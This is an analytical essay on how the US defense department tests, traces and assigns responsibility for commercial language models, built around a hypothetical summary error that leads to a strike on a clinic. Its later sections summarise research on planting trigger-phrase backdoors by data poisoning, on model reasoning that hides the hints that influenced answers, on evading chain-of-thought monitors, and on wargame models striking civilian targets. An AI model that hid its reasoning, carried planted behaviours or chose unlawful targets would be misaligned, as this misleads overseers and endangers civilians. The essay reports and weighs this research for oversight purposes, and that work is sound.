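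Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that administrative tasks can feed into critical decisions and that small errors accumulate on the way. For example, a wrong figure in a maintenance summary could reach the officer deciding which vehicles go on a mission. Her argument is convincing for logistics and intelligence, but much less so for newsletters. Excluding combat therefore does not by itself identify the low-risk uses, and "anything except combat" is nearly as broad a description as "any written task".

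### Two tests with military content

Researchers have begun to write tests for particular military tasks. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), funded partly by the US Office of Naval Research, tests whether models know the rules that bind American service members. The researchers took clauses from the law of war, the rules of engagement and the Joint Ethics Regulation, which covers professional conduct. They used Claude, GPT and Gemini models to turn the clauses into multiple-choice questions, then removed near-duplicates and checked the questions by hand.

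The final set has 519 questions in 12 categories. In one question, a strike would probably kill 15 civilians, and the model has to pick the rule that limits the attack. The rule is that the expected civilian harm must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and that the attackers must take feasible precautions. Another question concerns an ethics official's duty to answer when asked about a senior officer's financial disclosure.

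Johns and colleagues tested 21 models without giving them worked examples or asking them to reason step by step. Average accuracy ranged from 81.1 percent for Mistral 7B, a small open model, to 95.4 percent for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. Even the stronger models did worse on moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees. The researchers counted a refusal as a failure, since every question concerned lawful conduct. The highest refusal rate was 1.7 percent, or nine questions, and the GPT and Gemini models refused none.

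An accuracy of 95.4 percent means about two dozen wrong answers, so no model in the test came close to a 1 percent failure rate. A perfect score would have shown, with 95 percent confidence, a failure rate below about 0.6 percent on questions of this kind. The test is easier than real use in that each question comes with three possible answers, which officers do not normally give the staff assistant. But it may be harder in another way, because the models had to recall the rule, while an officer can attach the relevant manual.

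Johns and colleagues propose that procurement officers use the benchmark to screen models before they enter secure networks. They also state that it does not cover long-term planning, deception by an enemy or uncertain sensor data, and that a high score does not show readiness for autonomous use. They chose mostly small models, suited to limited hardware in the field, and several were already old when the paper appeared in May 2026. The scores are therefore weak evidence about the current models on GenAI.mil. The question set is more useful than the scores because a tester can run it on a new model quickly and cheaply.

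*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested models' behavior rather than their knowledge. Drinkall adapted a 2024 wargame that Rivera and colleagues had used to measure how readily models escalated a crisis, and studied which targets the models chose. In each simulation, one model played all six nations in an air conflict lasting 14 turns. Each nation could take up to three actions per turn from a list of 30, which included five strikes on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as power stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1.

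Every model chose civilian targets in some simulations. LLaMA 3.1 did so in 66.7 percent of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini 2.5 in 16.7 percent. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini 2.5 0.90. The strikes also became more harmful as the simulations went on. Drinkall assigned each civilian and dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths based on past attacks, and the average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

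These results depend heavily on how a tester defines a trial. Six nations can each take up to three actions in each of 14 turns, for a maximum of 252 actions per simulation. If the nations used their full allowance, civilian strikes were about 0.4 percent of Gemini 2.5's actions and 0.6 percent of GPT-4o's. Both models would meet a 1 percent limit per action, yet Gemini 2.5 chose a civilian target in roughly one run in six, and GPT-4o in roughly one in three. A tester who scores single answers could therefore approve a model that often goes wrong somewhere in a long task. With only 30 runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of Gemini 2.5's runs that included a civilian target is about 6 to 35 percent.

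Drinkall acknowledges that the study may have encouraged aggression because half of the available actions were strikes. There was no human comparison group, and all three models were off-the-shelf versions that have since been replaced. Playing six fictional nations is also a different task from advising an American staff that has lawyers. The study is weak evidence about how often a deployed system would recommend an unlawful strike, but better evidence that models differ substantially under identical conditions. A department that replaces one vendor's model with another's therefore cannot assume that the old test results still apply.

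### What the department disclosed before the 2025 awards

In summer 2025, DefenseScoop asked the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office how it had vetted the models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI before awarding the companies contracts. An official replied that the department would assess the models' opportunities and risks "as part of" the prototyping work. The official added that the department was following "risk management practices" but declined to say more.

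Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had led the department's AI center when it adopted the principles, thought the office had missed an easy chance to mention test and evaluation. In his view, confidence in a model for operational use has to come from both the companies' internal tests and the government's own. He also wanted to know whether the vendors had handed over their model weights (parameters), which would let the government examine the models more closely. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share its weights and that it conducts "rigorous safety testing," but it did not describe any tests done with or for the department. The other three companies did not respond.

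Khlaaf said that testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than the department spent on these contracts. She judged from public results that the models would probably fall short of the usual standards for critical military systems. She also pointed out that the department had recently halved the office that oversees operational testing.

The public record does not show whether the department tested the models before the awards. It may have tested them confidentially, and it could properly buy access to a model in order to test it. Khlaaf accepts that some experimental contracts may not need prior testing, but she does not think these qualified, because the department had announced them as a response to critical national security challenges. The reliable principle does not forbid signing a contract before testing, but it does require the department to define uses and test within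 them. The official who answered for the department did not identify any defined uses or tests.

Khlaaf also cited an episode from the same summer, when xAI's Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". She attributed this to a change in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a vendor places before the user's input. Such a change takes minutes and doesn't alter the model's parameters. If the department retests only when it receives a new model version, it can miss a prompt change that affects the answers on every task.

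### The 30-day rule

The Department of War's AI strategy memorandum of January 2026 makes this harder. Hegseth required the latest models within 30 days of public release and made that speed "a primary procurement criterion". He created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The 2020 principles are department policy, so the board could presumably waive testing that only they require.

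Hegseth's instruction on testing is ambiguous. He ordered the department to eliminate "blockers to" a list of activities that includes data sharing, contracting, and test and evaluation. Read literally, this means removing whatever slows testing, which would help testers. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he counts testing among the obstacles. The second reading fits the rest of the memorandum better. Hegseth writes that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and he bases future funding mainly on how much people use the systems and how much the systems help the mission, without asking for a failure rate.

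ChatGPT's rollout shows how long a first approval can take. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the plan on February 9. In June, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) gave a launch date that slipped by almost two months. The product went live on August 31, 203 days after the announcement and, according to the news site Defense One, after months of security testing. Contract or engineering problems may explain part of the delay. Vincent adds that the product has cleared Impact Level 5, the department's highest authorization for cloud systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data. That clearance concerns how well the system protects data, and security testing does not show whether ChatGPT's summaries leave out important reports.

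Despite the 203 days, meeting the 30-day rule is quite feasible if the department puts new versions on a platform it has already approved and a change of version triggers little new testing. A month is also long enough for the trials counted earlier if the reviewers and test requests are ready in advance. It is too short to identify the uses, collect requests and find experts after the vendor has released the model.

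The department has a serious argument for speed. Hegseth writes that frontier models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day" and that the department cannot work with models that are "months or years old". If an old model stays in service, officers go on receiving errors that a newer one would have avoided, and known weaknesses stay open to attack. A testing rule based only on the danger of the new model does not account for these problems.

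The results from Johns and colleagues only partly support the argument. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 89.6 percent and GPT-4o 95.4 percent, while Meta's models rose from 88.7 percent for LLaMA 3 8B to 94.3 percent for the larger LLaMA 4 17B. Google's and Anthropic's models did not improve. Gemini 2.5 scored 94.1 percent, slightly below Gemini 2.0, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 93.1 percent against 93.3 percent for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. Differences this small could easily be chance in a test of 519 questions. Even where a newer model is better overall, an officer who relies on it for one task needs to know whether it has become worse at that task.

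Testers can check this with regression testing, which the board listed among its definitions. They rerun earlier tests after a change to see whether anything that used to work has broken. For a language model, they would put the same requests to the old and new versions and have experts examine the cases where only the new one fails. This would show whether replacing the model is likely to do more good than harm on the tested tasks, though it would not establish a failure rate below 1 percent for every use. An official has to decide whether to replace the model every time a vendor releases a new version. The official could decide within 30 days if the department had kept a set of real requests with marked answers, and would otherwise depend largely on whatever the vendor chose to disclose.

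## Traceable: knowing how a purchased model was made

The traceable principle is meant to make officials less dependent on what vendors choose to disclose, by having people in the Department of Defense understand how its AI systems were made. In 2019, the Defense Innovation Board wanted the department's AI engineering to be "sufficiently advanced" that "technical experts" would have an appropriate understanding of the technology, the development process and the operational methods. In 2020, the department replaced "technical experts" with "relevant personnel" and dropped the reference to engineering. Both versions call for "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation".

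The 2020 wording is broader because "relevant personnel" can include a contracting officer or a commander. It also doesn't specify whose personnel they are. A vendor could argue that its system is traceable because its own engineers understand the model and keep auditable records. Under that reading, a contracting officer would have nothing to ask for, so it makes more sense to apply the phrase to the department's own people.

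### The records the board had in mind

The board described two stages of record-keeping. During development, the department's staff should receive the design documents and data sources. The board recommended datasheets, which record a dataset's purpose, contents and suitable uses, and how it was collected, cleaned and labeled. A model card similarly reports a trained model's intended uses and how well it performs under different conditions.

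The board wanted staff to regularly test systems in service with hypothetical cases, to check for bias, brittleness or behavioral drift. It also suggested after-action reviews, which reconstruct what a system did in a deployment, and logs of who used the system and for what purpose.

All of this can be done for the vehicle detector. Suppose it starts marking haystacks as trucks. The department holds the images, the labels and the record of each training run, so an engineer can look for the cause. She might find that labelers drew boxes around tarpaulin-covered trailers, which resemble haystacks from above. She can then add labeled haystacks to the training images, retrain the detector and see whether the error disappears.

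If the staff assistant leaves the one dissenting report out of an intelligence summary, a reviewer may want to know how the vendor made the model, why the model produced this particular summary, and who requested it, from which documents and for what purpose. Because the department bought the model, it lacks most of the evidence about how the vendor made it. The design of neural networks limits what anyone, even the model's owner, can learn about why it produced a particular output. But the department can record its own staff's use of the model as thoroughly as it likes.

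### What vendors disclose

A vendor normally publishes a system card with a major model. The card covers the model and its safeguards, and typically reports benchmark scores, tests for dangerous abilities, red-teaming results and known weaknesses. It usually describes the training data only briefly, as some mixture of public web pages, licensed material, data from users or paid contractors, and machine-generated text. It seldom identifies the main sources or their shares, the rules for filtering them, or the examples and ratings used in later tuning.

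*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured such disclosure at 13 companies, using 100 yes-or-no indicators. Two team members scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4 percent of the time, and the companies could then contest the results. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Part of that fall may reflect a harder test, since 55 indicators were new and several others were stricter. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36.

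The table shows the percentage of indicators each company met on six subjects. It lists the three vendors now on GenAI.mil, then Anthropic, with IBM for comparison.

| Subject | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Anthropic | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired its data | 33 | 8 | 0 | 25 | 100 |
| Size and makeup of the data | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Basic facts about the model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 100 |
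| Risks | 20 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Measures against those risks | 40 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Rules on acceptable use | 80 | 60 | 60 | 100 | 80 |

The four vendors therefore disclose much more about what customers may do with a model than about what went into it. The basic facts in the third row include the model's size and architecture. Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. A model that has seen the test questions in training can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure, so this gap makes the system card's benchmark scores weaker evidence of ability too.

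Vendors have since replaced the 2025 models in the table, but the pattern also appears outside that index. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, only 7 of 39 models came with full documentation of how the developer had selected and prepared the data. For 38 of the 39, the provider did not describe which kinds of AI system the model was suited to, so a buyer would usually not find a defined use in the vendor's documents.

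Both projects measured what companies tell the public. A vendor could tell the department more in confidence, and the traceable principle requires only that the relevant personnel have the information. The department may therefore know more than a low score suggests, but it has to ask the vendor for whatever is not public.

### Why vendors keep the data secret

Wan and colleagues attribute much of the secrecy to copyright lawsuits and competition. A list of training sources can help a copyright plaintiff, and Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one such case. Details of computing power and methods could help a rival. AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque* reports that xAI has challenged a California law on training-data disclosure as a threat to its trade secrets, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published the required documentation in varying detail.

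These pressures affect every developer, yet IBM met every indicator on data. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) adds that IBM alone gives outside parties such as auditors access to its training data. Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure depends heavily on how much a company cares about it. That seems right but incomplete, because IBM puts the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, and a company that has spent far more on a leading model has more to protect.

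Being a large customer may help the department obtain disclosure. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies selling mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest on data, computing and other inputs. With only four such companies, this is weak evidence that buyers' demands produce disclosure. Confidential inspection by department staff would address the worry about competitors fairly well. It would offer less protection against copyright claims, because a plaintiff could still try to obtain the records in court.

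### What undisclosed training data can hide

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that debate about AI and national security has focused on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons at the expense of intelligence, surveillance and finding targets, which are closer to actual practice. They treat a model's training data as its specification, because the data shapes its behavior more distinctively than the software or hardware does. On this view, a buyer who doesn't know what is in the training data lacks the model's specification.

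They see two dangers in this. Commercial models learn from personal information that developers scrape or buy, and that information could be used for surveillance or for drawing up lists of targets. An enemy with ordinary access to a commercial model can also sometimes extract training data or work out whether a given record was in the training set. They conclude that it may be necessary to insulate military systems and personal data from commercial models.

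The argument about shared weaknesses is the stronger of the two. Someone with a subscription to a public chatbot can search at leisure for inputs that also defeat a related military model. The evidence on targeting is more indirect. Khlaaf and colleagues cite Gospel and Lavender, systems that Israel used in Gaza, as precedents for error-prone predictions with many civilian deaths, but acknowledge that neither is a foundation model. Full insulation would also remove most of the abilities for which the department buys commercial models. It would be easier to justify for a targeting aid than for the staff assistant's routine letters.

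A further danger is data poisoning, in which someone plants material in a training set to change how the finished model behaves. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested how much material this takes. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on amounts of text suited to each size. They mixed in documents that taught the model to produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. About 250 of these documents were enough at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest, the planted text was roughly 0.00016 percent of the total.

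In this experiment, more clean text did not dilute the effect. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. However, gibberish is simple to teach and easy to notice, and leading commercial models are much larger than 13 billion parameters. The experiment does not establish that 250 documents could teach a model to leave certain reports out of summaries.

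*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that replacing 0.001 percent of a training set's tokens with medical misinformation made the resulting models more likely to repeat medical errors. These models did as well as clean ones on the standard medical benchmarks, so a tester who relied on those benchmarks would have missed the damage. Checking the models' answers against a structured database of medical knowledge caught most of the harmful ones, and a buyer can do this without seeing the training data.

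Access to the data would not fully solve the problem either, since a few hundred documents are hard to find among billions. But a record of sources and filters would at least let an investigator check whether a suspect website was in the training set, so the department would not have to take the vendor's word for it.

### Why a model gave a particular answer

Even a complete training record would not explain why a language model left a particular report out of a summary. The model computes each token from billions of parameters, and nobody can yet use that computation to fully explain the omission. The vehicle detector has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because it is normally a neural network too. Its owner can trace a false alarm to bad labels by retraining and testing, but cannot translate the detector's calculation into a list of reasons. The 2019 board recognized this difficulty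 and called understanding the logic behind a recommendation critical to trust, at least in the near term.

Unlike the detector, the staff assistant can produce an explanation in fluent English on request. Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer. A reviewer might reasonably treat that text as a record of how the model reached its conclusion.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored one of the options. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1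 39 percent. Further training on tasks that reward correct answers raised the proportion at first, but it leveled off at 28 percent on one set of questions and 20 percent on another.

Both models are old, and the figures may not hold for the models on GenAI.mil. The questions were also easy enough that a model could use a hint without writing about it. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) found that models had trouble hiding what they were doing when a task was too hard to complete without written reasoning. Stated reasoning is therefore useful evidence, particularly on hard problems, but an auditor should not treat it as a full record of how a model reached its answer.

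Checking the output directly is often more productive. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) lists citations, confidence scores and written justifications as ways to make a model's answers more transparent. If the assistant attaches a citation to each sentence of its summary, an officer can compare the sentences with the sources and notice that the summary never cites one of the reports. She then knows what is wrong with the summary, but not what caused it. This method works less well for a supply plan, because the mistake may be an assumption that isn't in any document.

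### What rights come with the purchase

When the department pays a contractor to develop software, it normally obtains broad rights to use and change the software, and it can require in the contract that data and documents be delivered. It learned the importance of these terms from its weapons programs. Trope cites a 2006 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, which found that the Army and Air Force could not maintain some systems, including the C-17 and F-22 aircraft, as they wished because they lacked rights to the technical data.

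In August 2025 the department issued a guide to intellectual property in AI programs. According to Trope, the department usually seeks rights to the data it needs to install, operate and maintain a system and to train its users. Those rights do not normally cover upgrades. The department wants upgrade rights for AI so that it can adapt a system to new threats without depending on the original vendor (known as vendor lock).

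Different rules apply to commercial software. Under the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, the department's procurement rulebook, contracting officers have long had to accept the license a vendor customarily offers the public, provided it is lawful and meets the users' needs. They may not require a vendor to hand over technical information it does not customarily give the public, except to document changes the government paid for. A language model on a vendor's cloud is arguably a service rather than software, in which case the department may not receive a copy.

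A contracting officer buying the staff assistant can therefore ask for a datasheet, but under the usual commercial terms she cannot require one. The vendor may still agree to provide it, and some experimental agreements fall outside these rules and leave the matter to negotiation. The traceable principle is a reason for her to negotiate for the records, but it does not specify which records would be enough. The contract documents released so far relate to the wider dispute over who sets the limits on use.

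### The intelligence agencies' guidance

U.S. intelligence agencies, several of which are part of the Defense Department, have guidance specifically for buying foundation models. Under the *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance* (2024), an agency should review a model's purpose, intended uses and functions before acquiring it. The agency should also review the training data, but only "to the extent reasonable and practicable". The guidance places no duties on vendors and does not list any documents for them to supply.

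The guidance mainly concerns Americans' privacy. Intelligence agencies work under strict rules once they have "collected" information about US persons, and commercial training sets contain a lot of it. The guidance therefore states that acquiring a model does not generally count as collecting its training data. Whether it does in a given case depends largely on whether the agency can access the data in its original form and has the authority and intent to do so. This test may discourage traceability, since an agency that obtains the training data for an audit comes closer to having collected it.

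*The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026) identifies another perverse incentive. An agency that trains a model further on protected information must follow its rules on querying, retaining and sharing that information. Those rules suit a database, where an official can find and delete a record, but a trained model stores patterns in its parameters, not separate records. Feldman expects cautious agencies to avoid building or adapting models and to buy commercial ones that they cannot inspect, but does not cite an agency that abandoned a project for this reason. Still, the legal mismatch is real, and it discourages agencies from using the systems they could trace best.

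Government lawyers are supposed to review the interim guidance every six months, but Feldman reports that no revision has become public. Defense One (2026) reported in March that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence was developing a new policy framework and standards to speed up AI adoption. A provision of the U.S. Code goes further than the interim guidance, calling for minimum documentation requirements for AI that the intelligence community buys from third parties and for standards on documenting synthetic training data. Writing such requirements into contracts would make clear what vendors have to supply.

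### Open-weight models

The department could instead use open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download. It could then run a model on its own networks and keep one version for as long as it wanted, so a vendor could not change the model unannounced. To help investigate a particular output, its engineers could rerun the original request under the same settings and examine the model's internal calculations.

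It would reveal much less about how the developer made the model. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documents for 41 model releases against 24 indicators on initial training from the transparency index. The 27 open-weight entries met an average of 5.19 indicators. The 14 entries whose developers also provided substantial access to training code and data averaged 16.07, partly because that access helped define the group. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases came with a full account of the data, though it notes that a Swiss public consortium has released a model's weights, data and training code together.

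Islam and Zaman also compared successive releases within model families. Disclosure fell in 11 of 24 comparisons, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. For the first Llama model, Meta named its data sources and the share of each, but it gave no equivalent breakdown for later versions. A department that adopts new models within 30 days cannot assume that the file it compiled on the previous version still applies.

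Adapting an open model adds another gap in the record of how it was made. According to Feldman, staff on classified networks already use Defense Llama, a version of Meta's model that the contractor Scale AI trained further on military doctrine and the law of war. The department can ask Scale AI for a datasheet on the added material, but that would not cover what Meta used to train the original model. Open models also lag the best closed ones by about four months, according to an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that Mozilla cites. That delay is tolerable for most paperwork, but less so for tasks where the newest models are clearly better.

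### Recording who used the model and for what

The department can keep a record of use without knowing a vendor's secrets. For each request, the website staff use to reach the model can store the user, the time, the model version, the standing instructions, any attached documents and the full output. Storage is not a serious obstacle. If two million people each made 50 requests a week and each record took 20 kilobytes, the week's text would total two terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive, though attachments would add to that. For an agent, the log must also include every tool the software called and what came back.

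The purpose of a request is harder to record. An officer who asks the staff assistant to compare two sergeants may be writing a reference or deciding a promotion. The website could ask for the purpose before high-stakes work, but users who are asked too often will type anything. The logs would also contain personal and operational secrets, so the department would have to restrict who can read them.

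The U.S. Intelligence Community guidance also calls for agencies to explore ways of marking information about Americans that a model returns, and any product containing it, so that a reader can trace it to the model and the activity that generated it. The department could mark the staff assistant's summaries in the same way. If the dissenting report proved important, a reviewer could then find every briefing that had relied on the faulty summary and warn the recipients.

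## Responsible: human judgment over what a model produces

The responsible principle concerns who should answer for what happens after a model produces a faulty summary, which a log identifying the officer who requested it doesn't settle. In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board recommended that human beings use "appropriate levels of judgment" with AI and remain responsible for the development, deployment, use and outcomes of the Department of Defense's systems. The 2020 wording, which appears in the department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), places the duty on "DoD personnel" instead of human beings, adds "care" to judgment, and no longer mentions outcomes.

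These changes matter more for a purchased model than for the vehicle detector. "Human beings" would include the OpenAI engineers who trained ChatGPT, whereas "DoD personnel" excludes them. Yet the 2020 principle still makes the department's personnel responsible for "development", even though none of them developed ChatGPT. The most sensible reading is that officials are responsible for choosing a model that someone else developed. Removing the word "outcomes" probably excuses nobody, since commanders answer for results under other rules, but the principle no longer expressly connects the use of an AI system with its consequences.

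### Who answers for what

The board regarded AI systems as tools without legal or moral agency, so people must bear all responsibility for them. It described that responsibility as a nested set, an idea from Heather Roff's earlier papers on autonomous weapons.

Before anyone uses a system, the officials with authority over its requirements, design, purchase, testing and training are responsible for it. Their authorities often overlap, and the board wanted them to feel "ownership" from the outset because organizations tend to trace responsibility only after something goes wrong. During hostilities, commanders and operators are responsible under the law of war, the rules of engagement and a chain of command that makes each person's duties clear. Afterwards, the department can hold its own people accountable under military law, and other countries can hold the United States responsible as a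 state for internationally wrongful acts by its forces.

For the vehicle detector, an investigator could name the people in most of these roles, but the nested account fits the staff assistant's paperwork poorly. An officer who uses the assistant to write an unfair personnel evaluation is not taking part in hostilities, so the account identifies only those who bought and tested the model. The principle still applies to that officer, but the board never explained what responsible use in an office involves.

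### What the commander has to know

The board compared a commander's use of AI to consent and held that this use must be voluntary, intentional and informed. It treated the commander's choice as the voluntary one because operators may be under orders to use a system. To be intentional, the choice must not be accidental or arbitrary. To be informed, the commander needs training, knowledge of how the system behaves, and as much information about the situation as circumstances allow.

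This reasoning assumes that one commander chooses one system for one mission. A commander can learn that the detector misses 7 percent of vehicles in daylight over desert and decide whether that is good enough for the mission. With the staff assistant, it is hard to identify who made the choice. Hegseth told the whole workforce to use the models, so by the board's reasoning the voluntary decision was his. But when he made it, he could not have known what three million people would ask the models to do.

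The word "appropriate" has the same origin. The board quoted a 2016 statement in which American diplomats defended the word at talks on autonomous weapons. They argued that the right level of judgment depends on the weapon's functions, how the operator interacts with it, whether civilians are nearby, and the mission. A flexible standard makes sense for weapons, because a system that shoots down incoming missiles leaves less time for thought than one that attacks a building. But whoever applies the standard has to know the context, and an analyst who asks a language model for a summary may not know how a planner will later use it.

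### From a summary to a strike

Suppose an analyst gives the assistant twelve intelligence reports about a district and asks for a one-page summary. A May report describes a building on the canal road as a rocket store. A June report states that the rockets have gone and a clinic has opened there. The assistant writes, "The building on the canal road stores rockets (latest report: June)." Both details come from real reports, but the summary wrongly attaches the June date to the May claim.

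The analyst skims the page, finds it plausible and copies the sentence into a brief, which has no room for sources. A planner who wants to stop rocket attacks adds the building to a list of proposed targets. A lawyer considers whether a rocket store is a lawful target, which it generally is, and whether the strike would cause excessive harm to nearby civilians. The commander asks about the weapon and the timing, then approves the strike.

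The commander exercised judgment over the use of force, and the planner and lawyer contributed to it. All three may have been careful, but they believed the target was a rocket store, so nobody considered whether to strike a clinic. The analyst had the June report at hand and could have caught the mistake, but was judging a piece of writing without a decision about force in mind.

A commander who sees a box around a truck in a video frame knows that software probably drew it, but nothing in the brief distinguishes the assistant's sentence from one the analyst wrote. The commander therefore relied on AI without knowing it. This fails every part of the board's test of consent, even though a human approved every step.

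Blame is also hard to assign. The law of war judges commanders on the information available to them at the time, so the commander in this case may have done nothing unlawful. The analyst's carelessness falls well short of a war crime. The board, describing a research program on explainable AI, observed that a system's explanations can serve its users as "justifying or excusing reasons". A false summary can also provide such reasons to everyone who relies on it in good faith.

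The remaining question is whether the state is responsible. Lawyers disagree about whether a strike based on an honest and reasonable mistake of fact is internationally wrongful. The board cites Rebecca Crootof's *War Torts* (2016), which proposes holding states accountable for serious harm from autonomous weapons even when no individual acted intentionally or recklessly. Her proposal concerns weapons that choose their own targets, whereas in this example humans chose the building and an ordinary missile hit it.

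Anyone who puts a model's statement into a target file should first have to read the source behind it. This rule would help more than further debate about the word "appropriate" because it gives analysts and planners something definite to do. The Cove, an Australian Army website, has published draft procedures of this practical kind for units that use algorithms in targeting, because formal doctrine does not yet include them.

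### Why Directive 3000.09 does not cover the assistant

The board took its language about human judgment from Directive 3000.09, which might seem the natural place for such a rule. The department reissued the directive in January 2023 but kept the same standard. Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, called the revision "not a major policy change".

The Department of Defense also requires the controls of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to make clear to trained operators which actions they must perform and which the system will perform. Many autonomous weapons need approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, and again before fielding. Exceptions include some human-supervised systems that defend bases and ships. An approved weapon needs new approval if changes to its algorithms or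 intended targets take it outside the original approval.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that human judgment in this policy means broader involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than steering it by hand. The primer also notes that, contrary to a common misunderstanding, the directive does not ban autonomous weapons.

The staff assistant is not an autonomous weapon system, because it doesn't select or engage targets and only produces text for people to read. A guided missile that attacks a building a human has selected is at most semi-autonomous. The directive expressly excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so in the clinic example it may cover the missile but not the summary that put the building on the target list. A language model built into a weapon's targeting software would be different, because it would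 be part of the weapon.

The exclusion has a good reason. Weather forecasts also inform strikes, and sending each forecasting program to the vice chairman for approval would be absurd. But the assistant, unlike a forecasting program, has many uses and no long record of correct and incorrect predictions.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* instead proposes treating the software kill chain, the programs used from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right. This would work well for a program built to rank targets. It would be harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because the analyst's chat window became part of the kill chain without anyone deciding that it should.

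The department had a chance to settle this in 2026. On June 5, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked Hegseth in a letter how the department would reduce the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or curtailed human judgment. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reported that the update was still pending and recommended tightening the definitions because people routinely confuse them. The deadline passed on September 3, and no new text appears to be public, so the 2023 version remains the one to work from. The secretary must notify Congress's defense committees of any change within 30 days, but that does not guarantee publication.

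The memorandum has its own accountability clause. As Small Wars Journal (2026) summarizes it, commanders at every level are personally accountable for ensuring that AI does not censor speech, embed ideological bias or enable unauthorized surveillance. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* describes the clause more narrowly, with commanders accountable for keeping up with the rules on Americans' privacy and civil liberties. Neither summary extends this accountability to strikes.

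In Congress, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in June in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* covered a Senate committee's approval of rules on these technologies. A requirement of human authority would prevent a machine from firing on its own, but it would not have saved the clinic, because humans had authority over that strike throughout.

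### How many errors does a reviewer catch?

Human review protects people only if the reviewer notices mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it deserves. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI system. Participants who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and the effect leveled off among those who knew most.

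The participants were members of the public, and an aircraft has one correct identification, so the experiment does not measure how many errors an analyst would miss in a page of prose. Its main finding is still a concern for a department introducing AI to three million people, because a short course might make wary users overconfident. However, the experiment compared people with different levels of knowledge and did not train anyone.

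The number of faulty summaries that get through review depends on how many errors the reviewers catch. If staff produce N summaries, a fraction e of them contain a serious error, and reviewers catch a fraction c of those errors, then N × e × (1 − c) faulty summaries get through. Suppose 5 percent of 10,000 summaries, or 500, contain a serious error. Then 200 get through if reviewers catch 60 percent of the errors, and 400 get through if they catch 20 percent.

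Now suppose the vendor releases a model that halves the error rate, so only 250 summaries are wrong. If reviewers come to trust it and their catch rate falls from 60 to 20 percent, 200 faulty summaries will still get into the department's briefs, as many as before.

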